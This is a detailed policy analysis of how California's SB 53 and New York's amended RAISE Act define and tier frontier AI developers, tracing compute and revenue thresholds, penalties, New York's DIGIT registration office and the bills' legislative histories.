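Lower-tier developers don't face New York's $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file, because only large frontier developers have to file. The penalty's text refers more broadly to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without filing as required, and the act never defines a large frontier model.

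Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, an employee who works on critical safety risks can sue a lower-tier developer over retaliation. The court can order the developer to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. New York's act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

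The attorneys general may be able to use other laws against lower-tier developers. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the state to seek court orders and up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business's repeated illegal acts. Both AI acts say that their duties are cumulative with other law, which supports the argument that these general powers still apply. It is unclear whether a court would accept them as a substitute for penalties that the legislatures imposed only on the upper tier. California's penalty would also be small unless the court counted many violations.

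### New York's registration portal and DIGIT

Of the two states, only New York requires upper-tier developers to identify themselves to a regulator. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The rule therefore covers a lab that trains its models in Texas and offers them to New Yorkers.

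The statement gives the developer's business names, its office addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer's ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. This information should help officials find affiliates and check whether a developer meets the revenue test. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

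The office that receives these statements is DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that Governor Hochul proposed it in January 2026 to oversee the state's AI rules in general. The RAISE Act mentions only "an office" within the Department of Financial Services. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), published on the day Hochul signed the amendment, described the new office, reporting duties and registration as an expansion of the law. That description is fair for those parts, but the amendment also removed other duties.

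DIGIT was still a very small office in autumn 2026. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a September report by the local radio station WRFA. Other staff from the department were already working on the law, and Hochul said more full-time employees would join. *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua, says that Gilman was previously general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance software company, and that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act.

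The act charges large frontier developers for DIGIT's operating costs "in pro rata shares" but does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If the state recovered the full $10.4 million in one year through equal shares, each developer would owe about $2.1 million if there were five, or $1.3 million if there were eight. Either amount is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. These figures are rough, because the $10.4 million may include one-time costs and comes from a brief foreign report.

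A developer that failed to register for a year could owe $365,000 in daily penalties, plus its unpaid share. It might also face the $1 million penalty, since a disclosure statement is arguably a document the act requires it to transmit. Infobae reports that the state can act against companies that do not register, but that a spokeswoman would not explain how. The statute requires notice and a hearing before DIGIT imposes the daily penalty.

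National Law Review reports that the department wants summaries of internal risk assessments within 30 days after each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due on 30 April. Reviewing safety frameworks will take technical skill that a new office may lack. A state-backed research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT with these reviews and evaluate advanced AI systems independently.

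DIGIT must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. This would be the first official list of upper-tier companies under either law. DIGIT had apparently not published it by early December 2026, weeks before the registration deadline. The list will omit lower-tier developers and any company that should have registered but did not.

### Developers covered in December 2026

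Without an official list, the best evidence is a developer's own acceptance that the law applies to it. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic described its framework for complying with SB 53 and referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". The framework covers how Anthropic assesses the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first major AI company to give such details. Only the upper tier has to publish a framework, so Anthropic in effect accepted that it met both tests.

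It is less certain which other companies are covered. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Both companies clearly pass the revenue test. xAI's parent, SpaceX, which acquired it in February 2026, earns more than $10 billion a year, mostly from rocket launches and satellite internet. The Paypers and Infobae both name OpenAI alongside Anthropic as a company that must use New York's portal, though neither reports that OpenAI has done so.

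Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The range is plausible, but it rests on flawed reasoning. Brookings also states that no current model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If that were right, the law would probably cover nobody. These claims also conflict with the estimates that Carnegie Endowment cites and with Meta's published figures, which put a 2024 model at 38% of the threshold. The count is best treated as an informed guess about which companies are big enough.

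A voluntary safety policy is weaker evidence of coverage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. A company can publish such a policy regardless of how much compute it uses to train its models, so these twelve are at most candidates for coverage.

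In the table below, "confirmed" means the developer has accepted that the law applies to it. "Estimated" means outside analysts or commentators have put the developer above or below the threshold, and "unknown" means the public evidence is inconclusive.

| Developer | Upper tier? | Compute | Group revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (confirmed) | Own SB 53 framework | Yes |
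| OpenAI | Yes (estimated) | Outside estimates above the line | Yes |
| xAI | Yes (estimated) | Outside estimates above the line | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Google | Yes (estimated) | Named by Brookings without a figure | Yes |
| Meta | Yes (estimated) | Named by Brookings without a figure | Yes |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Named by Brookings; total unclear | Yes |
| Amazon and Nvidia | Unknown | Voluntary policies only | Yes |
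| Alibaba | Unknown | Undisclosed | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No (estimated, October 2025) | Below the line, according to Carnegie Endowment | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Undisclosed | Unknown |

The working total is therefore five developers, one confirmed and four estimated. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would bring it to eight, the top of Brookings's range.

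Diversified groups such as Microsoft and Amazon are covered only if they train a model of their own with enough compute to meet the threshold. Selling another company's model through a cloud service does not make them frontier developers. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need roughly six and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. The model was probably below the threshold, but a later one could easily exceed it.

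For Chinese developers, the statutes' territorial reach matters as well as their compute threshold. New York's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy, so the act may cover a developer that publishes an open-weight model New Yorkers can download. SB 53 has no similar territorial clause. If Alibaba trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, its group revenue would immediately put it in the upper tier, but collecting a penalty from a company with few assets in either state could be difficult.

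Well-funded labs with little revenue are the most likely members of the lower tier. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion that year. Either could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which cost roughly $70 million in computing at 2024 prices. Neither is publicly known to have started one. The lower tier has no confirmed members and may well be empty.

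### Forecasts of models above the line

Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. They expected more models to cross the threshold each year than the year before.

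The paper also tests a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That threshold would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. The growth in the paper's main forecast thus comes largely from keeping the threshold fixed while training runs get bigger.

These forecasts are hard to assess. Carnegie Endowment's "only a few" in October 2025 was below Epoch's figure of 10, though labs still had some time to reach it. Carnegie Endowment expected other major labs to cross the threshold soon, and Anthropic's statement two months later fits that prediction. Since then, leading labs have kept most of their compute totals secret, so outsiders cannot produce a reliable count for the end of 2026. Reaching even the low end of Kumar and Manning's range would take about one new model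 a month from October 2025 to the end of 2028, which seems achievable given how often the large labs release models.

The number of developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, because a company with twenty frontier models is still one frontier developer. But training a model above the compute threshold is likely to get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost less than $20 million by the end of 2029. Many companies with revenue far below $500 million could pay that. The compute test would exclude fewer of them, and the lower tier, which imposes duties but no civil penalties, could become the larger of the two.

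## How California narrowed coverage from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training-cost test. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and, in early July 2025, used it alone. Legislators added a revenue test later that month and gave the bill its present two-tier form in September.

### SB 1047

The June 2024 text of SB 1047, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

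Both tests were based on the model rather than the developer's revenue, so a start-up with no customers that had raised enough money for such a run would have had the same duties as Google. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of the threshold compute, so the bill would have covered no model then known to exist.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027. The staff saw reasons to lower or raise it. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and testing them would make little sense once developers were training models with a hundred times the compute.

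Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor, however, and falling computing prices would have made it the more important test. At Heim and Koessler's low 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run costs $100 million only when it reaches 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If that price halved, the run would have to reach 2.9 × 10^26. The division could then have cut the compute threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models. The staff noted that legislators might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous.

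The bill also reached some companies that had not trained the original model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount, the original developer would have stayed responsible for the altered copy, which the staff doubted was workable. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff took to be roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer could therefore have had to answer for changes that someone else made with very little data. By the time of the veto, the bill had a spending test for modified models, which Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* put at $10 million or more.

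SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut that training down. These duties would have applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators.

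### Newsom's objections

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security" about how well the law controlled AI, and that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

Newsom also complained that the bill covered too much, writing that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions – so long as a large system deploys it". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he faulted the bill for not taking into account whether a system operates in a high-risk environment or takes part in critical decisions. By his reasoning, SB 1047 would have regulated a huge model that only summarised meeting notes but not a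 small one that helped to run a power grid.

These complaints are compatible, since a threshold can both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Both are reasons to assess a system's actual risks instead of its cost and computation, as the message suggests. Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, and he convened a working group to study the question.

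### The working group's comparison of thresholds

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. After receiving more than 60 responses to the draft, they strengthened the report's criticism of thresholds based on compute alone.

The group compared four kinds of quantity that a threshold could measure:

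- the developer, for example its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, in money or compute;
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

The group started from the principle that a threshold should measure something relevant to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If it wants to stop people misusing a dangerous ability, it should test models for that ability. If it fears large-scale disruption, it should look at how widely people use the models.

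Practical problems can prevent a good match. A developer knows its compute budget before training but can count a model's users only after release. A rule about how to choose training data is hard to impose on a developer that learns it is covered after the model is on sale. Some quantities are also hard to measure or lack an agreed method, and outsiders may be unable to check the result. The group warned that rules that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered can lead to widespread non-compliance, and cited an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

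Compute does well on timing, and fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. Outsiders who operate or monitor the data centres can verify it to some extent. But the group found that it predicts risk poorly, because it does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how people use it. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms make any fixed threshold out of date. Developers were also shifting compute from training to inference (running a finished model), which a training threshold does not count.

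The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the group's conclusion that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". The group considered risk tests and measures of impact promising for that scrutiny, but it was unsure which tests were trustworthy enough, and open-weight developers may not know who uses their models.

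The group was less supportive of thresholds based on the developer. It called generic ones "generally undesirable" because small companies such as DeepSeek can make influential and potentially risky models. Such thresholds can also cover a very large company from another industry that is only trying out AI.

Finally, the group wanted a way to change the metrics as well as the numbers. Its example was the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations but lets the regulator consider other evidence, including test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model below the compute threshold.

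### SB 53 in July 2025

As amended on 8 July 2025, SB 53 applied to a "large developer", defined as anyone, regardless of size, who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

The Attorney General could have replaced this definition by regulation from 2027, and could have based the new one on model capabilities or financial resources instead of compute. This was close to the working group's advice, but the new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only send the legislature a proposal, because covering them required a new statute.

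Once a company was a large developer, its duties also covered its smaller foundation models. In its safety protocol, the forerunner of today's framework, it had to explain how it excluded any models as posing no material catastrophic risk. A company with one model above the threshold could therefore have left a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations out of the protocol, but it would have had to justify the omission publicly.

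Wiener agreed to add a revenue test at the committee's hearing on 16 July. To count as large, a developer now also needed gross revenue above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. SB 1047 had used the same figure as a floor on training cost, which a lab can reach long before it earns any revenue.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic had recently referred to the $100 million revenue figure in describing its own transparency framework. The analysis cites a post Anthropic published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. It identifies the figure's source but does not show that Anthropic asked for the amendment, a distinction that matters for later accusations about the company's influence.

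The committee's staff presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's doubts about compute, but this is a weak justification. The group wanted compute to trigger closer scrutiny of risk, whereas a revenue test exempts some developers from scrutiny without any assessment of their models. The staff's other reason, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, is much better and fits the group's principle that a legislature can use revenue when it aims to protect small companies.

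The July amendments also appear to have deleted a finding that the 10^26-operation threshold captured only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If that finding had been accurate, the revenue test would have been largely unnecessary. The finding was already doubtful, because the computing needed to reach the threshold cost only about $70 million.

### The September 2025 amendments

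The amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and divided developers into two tiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the higher threshold among changes that addressed opponents' concerns, which explains the increase but not the choice of $500 million.

The committee's staff described the bill as narrower, which is true overall but not for every developer. The July text exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less from all the developer duties. The September text covered these companies again, under the basic duties of the lower tier. It also counted affiliates' revenue, which the July text did not mention.

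The table shows how each version would have treated four hypothetical developers. Each developer has trained a foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $140 million on the computing.

| Developer | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, 16 July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Lower tier |
| Lab with $300 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Lower tier |
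| Lab with $2 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Upper tier |
| New subsidiary with no revenue, whose parent has $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Not covered, on a literal reading | Upper tier |

Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million thus helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. No developer in that range was publicly known to have trained a model above the compute threshold, so the increase may have affected no one at the time. It matters more for labs that grow into the range later.

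A less noticed amendment probably had a larger effect on the leading companies. The September text excluded foundation models at or below 10^26 operations from the main duties, even when a large frontier developer made them. The July text would have required a large developer releasing such a model to publish a transparency report or explain in its safety protocol why the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but the enacted law requires neither. If a company's best model ever falls below the compute threshold, this exclusion could matter more than the revenue threshold.

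The September amendments also replaced the Attorney General's power to change the definition with annual advice from the Department of Technology. The state's power to adjust the scope without a new statute had been partial under SB 1047 and broad under the July text, and these amendments removed it. The working group had asked for mechanisms to change both numbers and metrics. An advisory report loosely counts as one, but only the legislature can make the changes.

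### Simultaneous cuts in duties

The amendments that redefined who was covered also made a separate change, reducing what covered developers had to do. Some of the best-known cuts removed requirements added only seven weeks earlier. For example, in July the committee had added annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give a market for AI auditors time to develop, and the September amendments removed them.

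The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the comparison is less simple than it looks. The July amendments had created a scale:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first violation;
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing one with it;
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for each later one.

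The September text replaced the scale with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. This cut the maximum for the worst repeat offenders by 90%. It also raised the maximum for a late document that endangered nobody from $10,000 to $1 million and removed the 30 days allowed for correction. A court would probably impose far less for such a lapse, though the law no longer requires it to.

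Other cuts reduced the information that the state and the public receive. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they now send the state confidential summaries instead. The July amendments also required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds, and the September text dropped this requirement.

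The September text also narrowed when developers must report a loss of control. The July version would have required a report if the loss of control damaged property, including intangible property. The enacted law generally requires one only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, unless the harm amounts to a catastrophe. The July wording would probably have required reports of the AI agents' attacks in summer 2026 if the targeted systems suffered damage. Covering more companies would not have closed this gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already in the upper tier.

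The two kinds of narrowing partly duplicate each other. The September amendments raised the revenue threshold and lightened the duties together, even though removing annual audits weakened the case for a high threshold. Exempting a small company from a short list of disclosures saves it much less money than exempting it from annual audits.

### The veto compared with the law Newsom signed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to large models. A year later, he signed SB 53, which also applies only to large models and places its heaviest duties on large companies.

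SB 1047 already had a financial test, based on training cost. SB 53 replaced it with a test based on the developer's revenue, so more general-purpose models above the compute threshold count as frontier models. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $84 million would have fallen outside SB 1047, but it is a frontier model under SB 53. More models will fit this description as computing gets cheaper, though a developer with little revenue will have only the lower tier's duties.

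SB 53 does, however, contradict the veto's main point, because it does nothing about the smaller, specialised models that worried Newsom. SB 1047 applied to any AI model above its thresholds, while SB 53 applies only to foundation models, so a model designed solely for biology would be outside SB 53 even if its developer used 10^27 operations to train it. This change may have little practical effect, because specialised models are unlikely to need that much compute soon. Newsom also complained that SB 1047 did not take account of how people use a model, and SB 53 does not either.

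SB 53's lighter duties partly address the "false sense of security" objection. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the public might have taken a release as a sign that the model had passed a legal test of safety. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its own account of the risks and no official approves the model, which gives people less reason for false confidence. But the working group warned that people may read pre-release test results as assurances of safety, and SB 53 requires upper-tier developers to publish summaries of such results.

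SB 53 avoids one problem the working group feared and only partly addresses the other. The group worried that a revenue test would cover large companies that were only experimenting with AI, but SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. The group also worried that small developers of risky models would escape coverage. The law's lower tier reduces that problem, but only for developers above the compute threshold.

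DeepSeek, the group's own example, would not have been covered even without a revenue test, because its V3 model used about 3% of the required compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that industry groups cited the DeepSeek passage when they objected to SB 53's focus on large developers. But their example is an argument against the compute threshold, which excludes far more developers than the revenue test does.

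Newsom most likely changed his position because he cared more about the burden of the duties than about the exact scope. Legislators kept the compute threshold he had criticised but dropped SB 1047's mandatory shutdown capability, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its audit requirement. The working group had also reported by then, and Anthropic supported the new bill. The order of events does not establish which of these changes persuaded him to sign.

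## How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined its scope by the computation and money that went into a model, much as California's SB 1047 had. The final law uses SB 53's definitions nearly word for word. Governor Hochul required most of this change in December 2025 as a condition of signing, but legislators had already narrowed the bill before they passed it.

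### The bill as introduced in March 2025

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The New York State Assembly's original text defined a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model distilled from such a model, whatever it cost.

The duties fell on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The duties covered all of a large developer's frontier models. A lab with one $150 million model would have needed a safety protocol even for a small model that it distilled from the big one for $50,000.

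The bill also required a company to publish a safety protocol before training a frontier model that would make it a large developer, although the company could leave out the parts on testing.

Bores wrote in a memo that labs should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators removed two of these four measures, the outside audits and the whistleblower section, before they passed the bill and before Hochul made any demands. Bores explained that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

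### The bill as passed in June 2025

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the 10^26 and $100 million figures but changed several related details.

The March text counted the cost of all compute used to train a model, while the June text counted only the final training run. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on a run it abandons, then $90 million on the run that produces its model. The state could have argued under the March wording that the model cost $150 million, but under the June wording it cost $90 million and was not a frontier model. A lab could not lower the figure by owning its chips, because both versions, like SB 1047, valued compute at average cloud prices.

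Legislators also moved the $5 million minimum into the definition of a distilled frontier model, which freed large developers from duties for distilled models below that cost. They dropped the duty to publish a protocol before training and limited the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

The March text capped penalties at 5% of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The June text also replaced these percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same maximums for a developer that has spent $200 million on compute, and the fixed amounts are lower for any developer that has spent more. One that has spent $1 billion would have faced maximums of $50 million and $150 million under the March text.

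### Hochul's proposed replacement

Hochul called up the bill in early December, which gave her until 19 December to act on it. Her draft chapter amendment crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with language taken almost verbatim from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), whose reporters obtained the draft. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) also described the draft first-hand, while Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) relied on people who had read it. All three report that the draft closely followed California's law.

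The June bill's main provisions applied to developers that had built powerful models but did not yet have much revenue. Hochul's draft would have exempted those developers, as the journalist Issie Lapowsky explained in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The draft also left out the distillation clause.

At first there was little negotiation. One of Lapowsky's sources summarised the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Three people familiar with the talks told City & State that neither side seemed willing to move and that a veto looked likely if the draft was her final offer.

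Hochul copied California for consistency. Her signing statement, quoted in Government Technology, said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Julie Samuels, head of the industry group Tech:NYC, had argued during the talks that two matching state laws would amount to a national standard. Yet Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the group preferred some of the legislature's wording.

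The case against copying California's law was that it would achieve very little. The same developers already had the same duties there, so the main effect of an identical New York law would be to let a second attorney general punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

### What the sponsors won back

The two sides reached a deal that used California's law as the base, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the sponsors' main gains. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and the duty begins once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Their safety frameworks must be more detailed than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the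 law and can write rules.

The sponsors published their own list on the day of the signing, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). It adds penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and the developer fees that fund the office. Every item concerns duties or enforcement rather than which developers the law covers. Hochul got California's wording for the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

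The 72-hour deadline also matters less than it seems to, because the amendments cut the number of events that trigger it. Under the June text, developers had to report a theft of model weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's narrower triggers, which generally require actual harm. The June wording would probably have covered the attacks by AI agents in summer 2026.

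### The approval memorandum

Hochul complained in her approval memorandum that the June bill placed broad obligations on large-scale models without enough specificity. She then described remedies under which developers would publish frameworks with standardised criteria and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

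Her complaint was fair when applied to the duties. The June text required "appropriate safeguards" and banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it defined neither phrase. The final law's list of ten subjects for a safety framework is much more specific.

The complaint about specificity is a much weaker reason for changing who was covered. The June text defined its scope mostly with numbers, and a developer that had just paid for a training run would have known roughly what it cost. The main exception was the distillation clause, which covered a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. Engineers could easily disagree about whether a model met that description. The complaint could justify redrafting that clause, but it does not explain why a lab's revenue should matter more than its spending.

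Berman and Oberfield, lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King, also describe letting developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm as a concession, but the June text already allowed this in almost the same words.

### How the amendments became law

Bores introduced the Assembly version of the chapter amendment, A 9449, on 6 January 2026. The Senate version, S 8828, followed two days later and passed the Senate on 28 January, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026). The copies of the two bills published by the New York State Senate have the same text.

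The Assembly passed the Senate's bill, S 8828, on 11 March. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the bill reached Hochul on 20 March and that she signed it into law on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

### The passed and amended texts

The table compares the text that the legislature passed in June 2025 with the amended law.

| | Passed June 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
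|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations, any AI model | More than 10^26 operations, foundation models only; later training counts |
| Spending test | More than $100 million on the model's final training run, and more than $100 million in total on frontier models | None |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million for the whole corporate group in the preceding calendar year, upper tier only |
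| Distillation clause | A model distilled from a frontier model counts if it cost more than $5 million | None |
| University exemption | Accredited colleges and universities anywhere, for academic research | Accredited colleges and universities in New York, for academic research on AI models; also the Empire AI consortium |
| Territorial reach | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same |
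| Tiers | One | Two |
| Start of coverage | When the developer has trained a frontier model | When the developer starts training one |
| Buyer of all rights to a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; upper tier only |

The June text also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply. The amended penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so the state would have to rely on its general powers to seek such an order.

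The amendments also dropped a little-noticed rule about buyers. Under the June text, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the developer's duties. Under the amended law, a bank that bought such a model outright and never trained it further would not be a frontier developer, however large its revenue. If the bank bought the whole lab, the affiliate rule would apply. The drafters knew that models might change hands, since a large frontier developer must renew its registration when one does, but they did not say what duties the buyer would have.

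### Compute test and spending test

The June bill's threshold required both 10^26 operations of compute and a certain amount of spending. The amendments kept the compute requirement and replaced the spending requirement with one for revenue. Reports on the negotiation often gave the impression that revenue had replaced compute. City & State, for example, wrote that Hochul's version changed the threshold from "a computational cost of $100 million to revenue of $500 million", which is accurate about the money but omits the compute requirement.

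The phrase "computational cost" probably caused much of the confusion, because it can refer to operations or dollars.

The law puts companies with high computing power and little revenue in the lower tier, where the act's civil penalties do not apply. City & State also wrote that the change would exclude these companies, which is not strictly correct but is close to the truth about enforcement.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly reports that the amendments removed the cost threshold and kept the 10^26 compute threshold. But the law firm also says the December 2025 law required annual audits and protected whistleblowers. Those provisions were in the March 2025 bill but not in the version Hochul signed. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), which the law firm Hunton published a month after the June vote, is a more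 reliable guide to the text passed then.

### The distillation clause

The amended law contains no distillation clause, and distillation is not among the 16 terms defined in the New York State Senate's text of S 8828. MultiState's conclusion that the law does not cover distilled models is right for most of them, but a distilled model that itself takes more than 10^26 operations to train is still a frontier model.

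The clause would have extended the law to fairly small training runs. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the compute threshold.

Lapowsky reports that the clause was there to keep companies like DeepSeek within the law, because DeepSeek had reportedly trained its models by distillation. One of her sources said of Hochul's draft, "They just let China off the hook." It is doubtful that the June text would have covered DeepSeek in the first place. Three conditions had to be met:

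- The teacher had to be a frontier model in its own right, with more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. A student of a smaller model did not count, and neither did a student of a student.
- The distilled model had to cost more than $5 million.
- The developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, just above the minimum. At that cost, it would have needed about 18 such models, each distilled from a qualifying teacher model, to become a large developer. New York would also have had to prove what a Chinese company had trained on and how much compute had gone into the teacher model, a figure that another company often keeps secret.

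The total spending requirement affected only companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because a company with any other kind of frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on that model alone. The drafters wrote the distillation clause to cover companies that copy expensive models cheaply, but the spending requirement exempted those whose total spending was low.

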